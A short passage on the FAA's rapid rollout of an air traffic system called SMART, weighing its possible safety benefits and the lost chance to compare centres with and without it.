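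SMART could make air travel safer, though that is not its purpose. Fewer aircraft circling in bad weather would leave controllers more time and attention for emergencies. But airlines might use the extra capacity to schedule more flights, which would use up the time controllers had gained. A slower rollout would have let the FAA compare delays and controllers' workload at centres with and without SMART. The agency lost most of that opportunity by extending SMART to all 22 centres within seven weeks.
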